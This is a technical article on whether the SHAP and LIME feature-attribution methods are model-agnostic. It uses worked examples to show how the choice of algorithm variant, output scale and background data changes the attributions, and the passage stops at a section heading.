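# Are SHAP and LIME model-agnostic? How the choice of model and of background data changes feature attributions

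## What SHAP and LIME compute, and what "model-agnostic" can mean

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are widely used methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Both assign every input feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. A bank can use these numbers to tell an applicant which entries on a form raised the estimated risk of default, and a developer can use them to check whether a model relies on a column it should ignore.

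*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, describes SHAP and LIME as model-agnostic, meaning that they apply to any machine-learning model. The term also has stronger readings, which matter to anyone who wants to know whether an explanation is about the data or about one particular model. Telling these readings apart takes some knowledge of what the two methods calculate.

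A trained model can be treated as a function f that takes a row of feature values x = (x_1, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), such as a price or the probability of a disease. This notation omits how f was trained and whether it is stored as a short list of coefficients or as a thousand decision trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" An attribution is the answer for one feature and one prediction. A feature's global importance is the average of its absolute attributions over many predictions.

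### Shapley values as attributions

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Shapley's method adds the players one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the total. This change usually depends on who has already joined, so the method averages it over all possible orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to machine learning in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed it into SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output.

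Most models cannot run with empty columns, so SHAP needs a rule for the output when only some features are known. That rule is the value function v(S), where S is the set of known features. In SHAP it is an average. The known features keep their values, the missing ones take values from a set of other rows (the background data), and v(S) is the mean of the resulting outputs. There is more than one way to draw the missing values, and the choice of rows matters too. Once v is fixed, the Shapley value of feature j among d features is

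φ_j = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference in brackets is what j adds when it joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two features there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

In an example from Lundberg and Lee's paper, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. To explain the score of a patient with both, we can add the symptoms one at a time, counting each as absent until it is added. Adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, a contribution of +5. Adding it after cough lowers the score from 5 to 2, a contribution of −3. Fever's attribution is the average of the two, +1, and by symmetry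 cough's is also +1.

The two attributions add up to 2, which is this patient's score minus the score of someone with no symptoms. This always happens. In any order, the steps lead from v with nothing known to v with everything known, so they add up to the same difference, and averaging over orders preserves the total. With everything known, v is the prediction itself. With nothing known, it is the average prediction over the background data. Hence

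φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(x) − average prediction.

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy it along with two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first model must be at least as high as in the second.

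However, the uniqueness proof starts from a given value function v, and there are several to choose from. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reviews the published methods and finds that their Shapley values differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation, which leads to very different attributions. The paper concludes that the uniqueness result is meaningless in practice. That is a little harsh, since the theorem does rule out other ways of averaging, but it doesn't help in choosing v.

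### The linear case

For a linear model f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d with independent features, the whole calculation shrinks to one line. Independence means that knowing one feature carries no information about the others. So when feature j becomes known, its term moves from w_j × (mean of x_j) to w_j × x_j, and every other term stays where it was. The step has the same size in every order, and therefore

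φ_j = w_j (x_j − mean of x_j).

Suppose a model predicts monthly rent in euros as 200 + 10 × size − 20 × distance, with size in square metres and distance from the city centre in kilometres. The average flat measures 60 square metres and is 5 kilometres from the centre, so the average prediction is 200 + 600 − 100 = 700. For a flat of 80 square metres at 8 kilometres, the prediction is 200 + 800 − 160 = 840. Size gets an attribution of 10 × (80 − 60) = +200, and distance gets −20 × (8 − 5) = −60. The two attributions add up to +140, the difference between 840 and 700.

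The attribution therefore differs from the coefficient. For a flat of exactly average size, the attribution of size is zero, however much each square metre adds to the prediction. The formula in Lundberg and Lee gives the starting value as the intercept b, which would be 200 here, but the starting value and the attributions add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the average prediction, 700. The two values are equal if, for instance, every feature has a mean of zero.

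### LIME's local surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's outputs for inputs near the one being explained. This local surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

The procedure first describes the input by components that people can understand, such as the words of a text or the columns of a table. It then creates many variants of the input by keeping some components and replacing others. For a text, replacement can mean deleting a word; for a table, it can mean drawing a new value from some distribution. The original model predicts an output for every variant. Each variant gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and a weighted regression produces the coefficients. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g, within a family G of simple models,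 that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z is a variant of the input, and z′ is the same variant written as a string with a one for each component kept and a zero for each component replaced. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The last term, Ω(g), penalises the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of non-zero coefficients.

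The sickness score shows that LIME and SHAP can differ even in the sign of their attributions. For the patient with both symptoms, suppose LIME uses each of the four combinations of fever and cough once and halves the weight for every symptom removed. The score is 2 with both symptoms (weight 1), 5 with either one alone (weight ½ each) and 0 with neither (weight ¼). The best-fitting linear surrogate has a coefficient of −⅓ for each symptom, whereas SHAP gave +1 for each. Both calculations are correct. SHAP compares the patient with someone who has no symptoms, while LIME puts most weight on combinations close to this patient's, where losing one symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. If all four weights were equal, LIME's coefficients would also be +1.

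LIME's coefficients also don't satisfy the sum rule. In the example, the surrogate outputs about 2.9 for the patient, while the model outputs 2. Lundberg and Lee traced this to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. They derived different weights that make the same kind of regression, without the complexity penalty, return Shapley values, and named the method Kernel SHAP.

### What the original papers meant by "model-agnostic"

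The M in LIME stands for "model-agnostic". Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explainer should be able to explain any model, and so should "treat the original model as a black box". They wanted this because many of the best classifiers were not interpretable in themselves, and because a method that made no assumptions about f would also work on future classifiers.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the case at more length in their position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argue against the view that people should use only models they can read directly, such as short rule lists or small decision trees. Separating the explanation from the model lets developers pick whatever model is most accurate. It also makes a model easier to replace, because users go on seeing explanations in a familiar format, and it lets developers compare an old model with a new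 one using the same technique.

The format of the explanation stays the same across models, but its contents may change, and Ribeiro and colleagues expected them to. They explain the predictions of two sentiment classifiers for the sentence "This is not bad". One is a logistic regression on single words, and the other is a neural network that takes word combinations into account. For the network, LIME gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two together account for the positive prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?* they propose using explanations to choose between models. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with high accuracy on held-out posts, but whose explanation consists largely of words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A developer who sees this will prefer another model. The comparison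 would be useless if all accurate models received the same explanation.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, use the term more narrowly. They call two algorithms for estimating SHAP values "model-agnostic", Kernel SHAP and an older sampling method, because these need only the model's outputs. Four others, including the linear formula above, are each specific to a type of model and use its structure to run faster. The paper does not apply the term to the SHAP values themselves, and the consistency property even requires attributions to reflect differences between models in certain cases.

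### Three claims under one label

Later usage is looser. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, call SHAP "model-agnostic" and, a paragraph further on, "model-dependent", and they apply both words to LIME as well. There is no contradiction, because the two words answer different questions. It helps to split the label into three claims:

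1. The method runs on any model.
2. The result depends only on the model's input-output function and on the data chosen for the explanation.
3. Accurate models trained on the same data get about the same result.

The original papers assert the first meaning. The second is called implementation invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines two networks as functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and requires that such networks always receive identical attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without this requirement, attributions may carry information about the architecture, when the user asked about the prediction. The claim must include "the data chosen" because SHAP needs background rows and LIME needs a source of variants. For LIME, the settings and random draws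 must also stay the same.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reads the label in the third way, so that calling SHAP model-agnostic implies that the attribution "should reflect the data, not the architecture". The paper describes this as a common assumption and disputes it. Lundberg and Lee never wrote it, but anyone who trains one good model and presents its top features as the main drivers of the outcome is relying on something like it.

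A method can run on any model without being implementation invariant. For example, a procedure could open the file in which a model is stored and give all the credit to the feature listed first. It would run on any model, but two files can store the same function with the features in a different order, and the procedure would then give different attributions. Some of SHAP's fast algorithms also read a model's internal structure, so claim 2 needs checking for them. A method that only feeds in inputs and records outputs must return identical numbers for two models with identical outputs, as long as the data, settings and random draws are fixed. "Black box", taken literally, is therefore a stronger condition than "runs on any model", although people use the two phrases interchangeably.

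Implementation invariance does not guarantee that accurate models get the same attributions. In the rent example, suppose we leave out distance and the table gives each flat's size in both square metres and square feet. Model A charges 10 euros per square metre and ignores square feet, while model B charges the equivalent price per square foot and ignores square metres. They predict the same rent for every real flat. But if SHAP fills in a missing column without regard to the known one, then for the flat of 80 square metres it attributes +200 to square metres and 0 to square feet under model A, and the reverse under model B. This doesn't contradict Claim 2, because A and B are different functions: they predict different rents for an input of 80 square metres and 500 square feet, which no flat can have. Functional equivalence requires equal predictions on all inputs, including impossible ones.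 This is a much stronger condition than equal predictions on the rows of a dataset, which Thackshanaramana calls prediction equivalence.

### Which models count as accurate, and how to measure agreement

Testing claim 3 requires a definition of "accurate models". *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines them as a Rashomon set. Given a collection F of candidate models, a reference model (often the best available) and a margin ε, the Rashomon set contains every model in F whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. If the reference model misclassifies 10% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every candidate with an error rate of 11% or less. F may cover a single model class, such as linear models or boosted trees, or several.

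The term "Rashomon effect" comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it to the field in 2001. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) states that very different models can perform almost equally well on many datasets, especially when outcomes are so noisy that even the best model makes many errors.

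Collinearity, a strong correlation between features, also creates such variety, because a model can use one feature in place of another with little loss of accuracy. The two size columns are an extreme case. Salih and colleagues give the more ordinary medical example of high cholesterol and body mass index.

Models in a Rashomon set can disagree on individual cases. Two classifiers that each get 10% of cases wrong may err on different ones and so disagree on up to 20%. Even when they assign the same label, their probabilities can differ. If one model gives an applicant a 55% risk of default and another gives 95%, and both average 30% over the background data, the sum rule means that the SHAP values must total 25 points for the first model and 65 for the second. Requiring equal attributions would be too strict, so researchers mostly compare which features rank highest and in what order. The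 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compare explanations in much the same way, though many also check whether each feature's attribution has the same sign.

Rank correlation compares two complete orderings of the features. Spearman's version runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σr² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and r is the difference between a feature's two ranks. If one explanation ranks four features as age, income, debt, region and another ranks them as age, debt, income, region, the correlation is 0.8. Swapping debt and region instead would also give 0.8, even if both had attributions near zero. A low rank correlation can therefore come from reordering features that hardly matter.

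Top-k overlap avoids this by comparing only the top k features. If the top three are age, income and debt in one explanation and age, income and region in the other, they share two. Krishna and colleagues divide this count by k, which gives ⅔. The Jaccard index divides it by the number of different features in the two lists, which is four, and gives ½. Published overlap figures are comparable only if they use the same divisor and the same k, and neither version changes if the top three features are reordered.

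## Why SHAP can differ for two models that compute the same function

Claim 2, that attributions depend only on a model's input-output function and the chosen data, holds for some SHAP algorithms but not others. Whether it holds depends on what information the algorithm takes from the model.

### What each algorithm uses

KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs, so the SHAP library's documentation presents it as a way to explain "the output of any function". KernelSHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, which makes it a form of marginal (or interventional) SHAP. Conditional SHAP draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version and used KernelSHAP as an approximation that assumes independent features.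 That assumption concerns the data and not the model, so claim 2 holds for KernelSHAP.

Linear SHAP uses the model's coefficients as well as the feature means, but this doesn't cause equivalent models to get different attributions, because two linear models that agree on every possible input must have the same coefficients. The library also offers a mode that accounts for correlations between features. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains that this mode computes conditional expectations by assuming that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. That assumption may be wrong for a given dataset, but it doesn't depend on how the model was built.

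DeepSHAP, the version for neural networks, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. It extends DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a network's layers. Sarpong and Commey classify DeepLIFT by its "conservation rule", the quantity it passes back. For each background row, DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation on the explained input with its activation on that row. At a nonlinear unit, it multiplies the credit by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. DeepSHAP then averages the results over the background rows. This is fast, but the ratios depend on how the network divides its arithmetic among units.

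*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that made implementation invariance a requirement, shows that DeepLIFT violates it. Two very small networks are enough to see why. Write r(z) for the larger of z and 0, which is the most common nonlinear unit, and let

F = r( r(x_1) − 1 − r(x_2) ) and G = r( r(x_1 − 1) − r(x_2) ).

F and G agree on every input. For the input (3, 1) and the single background row (0, 0), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. In F, the input to the last unit rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises by 1. The ratio of output change to input change is one half, so the contributions of +3 and −1 that reach this unit become +1.5 and −0.5. G subtracts the 1 earlier, so x_1 contributes only +2 to the last unit. That unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are +2 and −1. The exact Shapley values are +1.5 and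 −0.5 for both networks.

TreeSHAP, for decision trees and ensembles of trees, comes in two variants. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) compares them in detail. Interventional TreeSHAP calculates marginal SHAP for a background dataset. It uses the tree's splits and leaf values only to get the tree's outputs faster, so its result depends only on the function and the background rows. A method can therefore look inside a model and still satisfy implementation invariance, as long as the quantity it calculates is defined by the function's outputs rather than the model's structure.

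Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. A trained tree stores how many training rows went down each branch, and the algorithm uses these counts as its picture of the data. Filom and colleagues write its value function as a recursion. To find v(S), start at the root:

- at a split on a known feature, follow the branch that the explained input takes;
- at a split on a missing feature, go down both branches and average the two results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way;
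- at a leaf, return the leaf's value.

For an ensemble, the algorithm adds up the results of all the trees. The counts belong to a particular tree and not to the function it computes, so two models that compute the same function can have different SHAP values.

### Two trees, one function

Suppose 100 training rows have two binary features. In 40 rows both features are 1, and in another 40 both are 0. In 10 rows only feature 1 is 1, and in the last 10 only feature 2 is 1. The outcome is 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise.

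Tree A splits on feature 1 first. If feature 1 is 0, the tree predicts 0. If feature 1 is 1, the tree splits on feature 2 and predicts 1 if feature 2 is 1 and 0 otherwise. Tree B does the same with the features swapped. The two trees make the same prediction for every input, including the rare inputs where one feature is 0 and the other is 1.

Now explain the prediction for (1, 1). At the root of tree A, 50 training rows go each way. Of the 50 with feature 1 equal to 1, 40 end in the leaf that predicts 1. The path-dependent entries for tree A are therefore:

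- nothing known: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.4;
- feature 1 known: follow the branch for 1, then average over feature 2, which gives 0.8;
- feature 2 known: average over both branches at the root, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5;
- both known: 1.

Marginal SHAP draws the missing feature's value from the whole dataset, where each feature equals 1 half the time. When only one feature is known, the average prediction is therefore 0.5, whichever tree is used.

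| Known features | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Either tree, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features, each attribution is the average of two steps. For tree A,

φ_1 = ½ [(0.8 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.45,
φ_2 = ½ [(0.5 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.15.

For tree B the numbers swap to 0.15 and 0.45. Marginal SHAP gives ½ [(0.5 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.3 to each feature under both trees. All three pairs add up to 0.6, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average of 0.4, so checking the sum would not reveal a problem.

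The difference comes from the entries for a single known feature. In this dataset, when one feature is 1, the other is 1 in 80% of rows. Tree A's entry for feature 1 is 0.8 because its second split lies inside the branch where feature 1 is 1, so the counts there cover only those rows. Its entry for feature 2 is 0.5 because the counts at the root cover all rows, whatever the value of feature 2. Tree A therefore uses the conditional value for feature 1 and the marginal value for feature 2, and tree B does the reverse. Using the conditional value for both features would make both entries 0.8 and again give each feature an attribution of 0.3.

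Zhou and colleagues call this the path dependency issue. At each split on a missing feature, the algorithm should use the probability of each branch given the earlier splits and the known features. Instead, it estimates that probability from the row counts alone, without conditioning on the known features. To correct this, they fit a small machine-learning model at each split to predict the branch from the known features.

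The two trees also differ in global importance. Averaging absolute attributions over all 100 rows gives feature 1 an importance of 0.325 and feature 2 an importance of 0.205 under tree A, and the reverse under tree B. Marginal SHAP gives 0.25 for both features. A user who plotted the averages for either tree would report a clear leading feature, even though the data are perfectly symmetric. A learning algorithm that rates splits by how well they separate the outcomes would rate the two trees equally, so the leading feature could depend on the order of the columns. Some of this difference averages out in a large ensemble. A forest with equal numbers of A and B trees would give each feature 0.3 at (1, 1), but equal numbers are not guaranteed.

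### How general the problem is

Filom and colleagues prove by example that path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks implementation invariance, meaning that it can give different attributions for two trees that compute the same function. They chose trees that would score almost equally well in training, because otherwise someone could object that training would pick the better tree and the other would be irrelevant.

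Their function has two features between −1 and 1. It equals 2.03 when the second feature is negative. When the second feature is positive, it equals 1 if the first feature is negative and 2 if the first feature is positive. The first tree has the second feature at its root, and the second tree has the first feature. The data is distributed across the regions so that the two root splits nearly tie on the usual criteria, with a remaining variance of about 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other. In the region where the function equals 1, which holds 27% of the data, the two features swap ranks between the trees for every input. The attributions to the first and second features work out at about −0.49 and −0.25 for the first tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 for the second. Marginal SHAP gives −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees. The root feature gets the smaller attribution here but got the larger one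 in the symmetric example, so a user can't correct the bias by always discounting the root feature.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, show that even the sign can change. In their Proposition 3.1, two trees again compute the same function of two features, each of which is either low or high. The function equals 10 when both are low or both are high, and −5 when they differ. The shares of the data are 20% for low-low, 60% for high-high and 10% for each mixed combination, which makes the average prediction 7. For an input with both features low, the entries are as follows: 7 with nothing known, 10 with both known, 5 with only the tree's root feature known, and −0.5 with only the other feature known. If the first feature is at the root, its attribution is

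½ [(5 − 7) + (10 + 0.5)] = 4.25.

If it is further down, its attribution is

½ [(−0.5 − 7) + (10 − 5)] = −1.25.

So a developer would conclude that the feature raised the prediction in one tree and lowered it in the other. The marginal value is 1.5 in both cases.

More data doesn't bring the path-dependent attribution closer to the marginal one. The entry of 5 comes from a branch in which two thirds of the rows have the value 10 and one third have −5. As the dataset grows, the proportions of rows converge to those same fractions, and the attribution converges to 4.25. In statistical terms, the proposition is that the estimate is not consistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the marginal value as the sample grows. Filom and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the conditional value, which the algorithm's designers were trying to estimate. Even a very large dataset therefore doesn't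 bring path-dependent values close to either kind of SHAP value, unless the features are independent, in which case the path-dependent and marginal value functions coincide.

Proofs by example don't show how often this matters, so Liu and colleagues also ran simulations and tests on real data. They trained boosted trees on two features with a correlation of only 0.3 and measured error against the trained model's marginal values. As they added background rows, the error of their own algorithm, FastPD, fell substantially, but the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not shrink. In a version with eight features, path-dependent TreeSHAP did noticeably worse at a correlation of 0.7. With uncorrelated features it was reliable, though still less accurate than FastPD, because counts deep in a tree come from few rows.

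For the real data, the researchers trained boosted trees on 96 public datasets and split each model's function into main effects and interactions, the pieces that make up SHAP values. They then compared the average size of the leading pieces under an exact calculation and under the path-dependent approximation. In 33 of the 96 datasets, the difference exceeded 30% for at least some of these pieces. The error in a SHAP value may be smaller or larger than that, because each value combines several pieces, but a problem that appears in a third of datasets is common enough to matter in practice. In a census dataset on who earns more than $50,000 a year, the exact calculation gave prime working age a slightly positive effect for husbands and a near-zero or slightly negative effect for wives, while the path-dependent approximation gave zero for both.

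People use the path-dependent variant because it is fast. Liu and colleagues timed the algorithms on a model of 20 trees, using 8,000 rows as both the background data and the inputs to explain. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took about 0.09 seconds and interventional TreeSHAP about 295 seconds. Newer algorithms have removed most of that gap. FastPD, for example, did the same job in 1.26 seconds without the approximation. Filom and colleagues derive a formula for trees that use the same split across each level, as those in the CatBoost library do. It computes marginal values from numbers stored in the trained model, without a separate background dataset.

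### Which variant runs by default

Many users never choose between the variants. According to the current documentation of the SHAP library, the default setting for TreeSHAP is "auto", which runs the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent variant otherwise. Passing only the model therefore produces attributions that lack implementation invariance, and adding a background dataset restores it.

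SHAP added the "auto" setting in version 0.47.0, in March 2025. Its *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52.0, from May 2026, as the newest release. Before the change, the nominal default was "interventional", and older papers describe it that way. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) specifies that this variant ran by default whenever the user supplied a reference dataset. The library shapiq defaults to the path-dependent mode, and Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular packages for boosted trees, use it too. The term "TreeSHAP values" therefore doesn't identify which variant a paper used, and readers need to know this, particularly if the features are correlated.

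The SHAP library also has an "approximate" option, which runs an older method by Saabas. That method follows the explained input down the tree once and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. At (1, 1), it would give 0.4 and 0.2 for tree A, and 0.2 and 0.4 for tree B. Filom and colleagues note that Saabas's method also fails implementation invariance, and the documentation warns that it puts too much weight on splits low in the tree.

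### Log-odds or probability

Even with an algorithm that satisfies claim 2, the Shapley values depend on which output is explained. A classifier often calculates log-odds first, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and then converts them to a probability p. The log-odds and the probability are different functions of the features, although they classify every case the same way and a user would call them one model. Their Shapley values are not simple rescalings of each other, because the conversion is nonlinear. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 95% only to 98%.

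Explaining a model's log-odds instead of its probabilities can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose a lender's model starts from log-odds of 0 for default, adds 2 for a late payment, and subtracts 9 for a guarantor. The applicant has a late payment and no guarantor, so the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 88%. The background data consist of four people without late payments, one of whom has a guarantor. On the log-odds scale, the late payment gets +2. The missing guarantor gets a quarter of 9, or +2.25, because the applicant differs from only one of the four people in this feature. On the probability scale, the comparison with that person has a limited effect because their probability of default is close to zero and can't fall much further. The late payment gets about 33 percentage points and the missing guarantor about 17.

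A further option mixes the two scales. KernelSHAP has a setting called the logit link, which averages the probabilities over the background rows first and converts each average to log-odds afterwards. The documentation of RAPIDS, a collection of data-science libraries with its own version of KernelSHAP, recommends it for keeping explanations in log-odds, which are "more naturally additive". But the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. For the same applicant, the results are:

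| What SHAP averages over the background rows | Late payment | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| log-odds | +2.00 | +2.25 |
| probabilities | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| probabilities, then converted to log-odds | +1.59 | +0.92 |

So even two sets of attributions labelled "log-odds" can disagree about the leading feature.

Software defaults can also make SHAP values differ. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeSHAP explains a model's raw output by default. That output is log-odds for binary classifiers built with XGBoost or LightGBM, but probabilities for scikit-learn random forests. If a boosted model and a forest produced exactly the same probability for every input, their default SHAP values would still differ. Explaining probabilities for both models removes this difference, but the option works only with the interventional variant of TreeSHAP.

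Researchers who compare models don't always have a common scale. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise sentiment from a language model's internal activations. They applied linear SHAP to the linear classifier and DeepSHAP to the neural network, using each model's output before it was converted to a probability, but they caution that the two scales are still not directly comparable.

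### Different algorithms on the same model

If the choice of algorithm and output matters this much, KernelSHAP and a model-specific algorithm may give different attributions for the same model. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, tested this on models that predict whether a compound acts on a given protein. They built ten datasets, one per protein, each with 1,305 to 3,858 active compounds and an equal number of randomly chosen compounds that they presumed inactive. A string of 2,048 ones and zeros described each compound, and a one usually marked the presence of a particular arrangement of atoms.

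On each dataset, Lamens and Bajorath trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer, and two support vector machines. A support vector machine classifies a compound by its similarity to training compounds. One of the two measured similarity with a radial basis function and the other with the Tanimoto coefficient. All the models were very accurate, so poor predictions can't account for the results. They then explained every model twice, once with KernelSHAP and once with an algorithm made for its type: interventional TreeSHAP for the forest, DeepSHAP for the network, and SVERAD and SVETA, which calculate Shapley values without sampling, for the support vector machines.

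For the random forest, the attributions from KernelSHAP and the model-specific method had a correlation of 0.97 (Pearson's, which compares the values and not only their order). For the network and both support vector machines, this correlation was low. But KernelSHAP gave similar explanations for these three models, with correlations of 0.94 between the two support vector machines and 0.76 and 0.74 between the network and each of them. So for these three models, switching the explanation method changed the attributions more than switching the model did.

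KernelSHAP also concentrated its attributions on fewer features. It assigned 90% of the total attribution to fewer than 20% of the features, whereas SVERAD and SVETA spread the same share over about 60%. All the methods found useful features. When Lamens and Bajorath removed the features that a method ranked lowest and retrained the models, accuracy dropped little until few features remained, and much less than after random removal.

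They suggest KernelSHAP's sampling as a likely cause. With 2,048 features there are 2^2048 combinations of known and missing features, and KernelSHAP can try only a tiny fraction of them. By default it runs the model 2 × 2,048 + 2,048 = 6,144 times per explanation, according to the formula in the RAPIDS documentation. That is few for a regression with 2,048 unknowns, and repeated runs can give different answers. However, sampling can't fully explain the difference, since KernelSHAP agreed closely with TreeSHAP on the same 2,048 features.

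A more likely reason for the exception is that the two methods were estimating the same values. Interventional TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate marginal SHAP, and they probably explained the same output, because a scikit-learn forest outputs probabilities directly. SVERAD and SVETA report their values on the log-odds scale. They also split up the similarity between compounds itself, which may well define a different Shapley game from filling in missing features with background rows. DeepSHAP uses background rows, as KernelSHAP does, but approximates the values with a layer-by-layer rule. The study didn't vary these factors one at a time, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

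Lamens and Bajorath recommend running a model-agnostic and a model-specific method side by side and checking whether they agree. The check is more informative if both use the same output scale, background rows and treatment of missing features. Otherwise, a low correlation may only mean that the two methods computed different quantities.

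## Filling in missing features: marginal and conditional SHAP

Marginal and conditional SHAP put different value functions into the same Shapley formula. Let x be the row to explain and X a row drawn at random from the data. S is the set of known features and R the set of missing ones. Then

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],
conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where E means an average over the data. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from height and weight, and we need v for a person two metres tall whose weight is missing. Marginal SHAP combines this height with the weights of everyone in the data, including people who weigh 45 kilograms. Conditional SHAP uses only the weights of people who are about two metres tall. If height and weight were independent, the two averages would be equal.

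Like marginal SHAP, exact conditional SHAP satisfies claim 2, because its value function depends on the model only through the input-output function, as *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* points out. But marginal SHAP also depends on the model's outputs for combinations of features that never occur, while conditional SHAP depends only on its outputs for realistic inputs. It follows, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, that two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs receive the same conditional explanation, even if they are different functions. (The "data manifold" is the region of feature space where real rows lie.)

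Conditional SHAP gives a different result for the two rent models, one of which prices a flat by square metres and the other by square feet. Marginal SHAP attributes +200 to whichever column the model uses and 0 to the other. Conditional SHAP attributes +100 to each column in both models, because either size can be calculated from the other.

### Two models, one prediction

Exact duplicates are rare, so this example uses two features that are only similar. Each is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Model A is 2·x_1 and model B is x_1 + x_2. Both models predict 2 at the input (1, 1). Their predictions are also close elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.97 over the whole distribution.

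Both models are linear, so we can get the average output by putting the average of the missing feature into the model. For marginal SHAP that average is always 0. For conditional SHAP, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the standard formula for Gaussian features:

mean of X_R given x_S = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S).

Here μ contains the means and Σ the covariances. With two standardised features, the formula reduces to the correlation times the known value, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The value functions are therefore:

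| Known features | A, marginal | A, conditional | B, marginal | B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| feature 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.9 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Model A ignores feature 2, yet its conditional entry for feature 2 is 1.8. Someone who knows that x_2 is 1 can expect x_1 to be about 0.9, and the model doubles x_1. The conditional attributions for model A are

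φ_1 = ½ [(2 − 0) + (2 − 1.8)] = 1.1,
φ_2 = ½ [(1.8 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0.9.

For model B, each feature gets ½ [(1.9 − 0) + (2 − 1.9)] = 1. The marginal attributions are (2, 0) for model A and (1, 1) for model B.

Marginal SHAP gives two very similar models quite different explanations, and conditional SHAP almost removes the difference. With a correlation of ρ, the conditional attributions are 2 − ρ and ρ for model A and (1, 1) for model B, so the explanations get closer as the correlation gets stronger. But at ρ = 0.9, x_2 receives 0.9 of a total of 2, even though model A never uses it. Anyone who read that number as an effect of the input would wrongly expect model A's prediction to change when x_2 changes.

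### True to the model or true to the data

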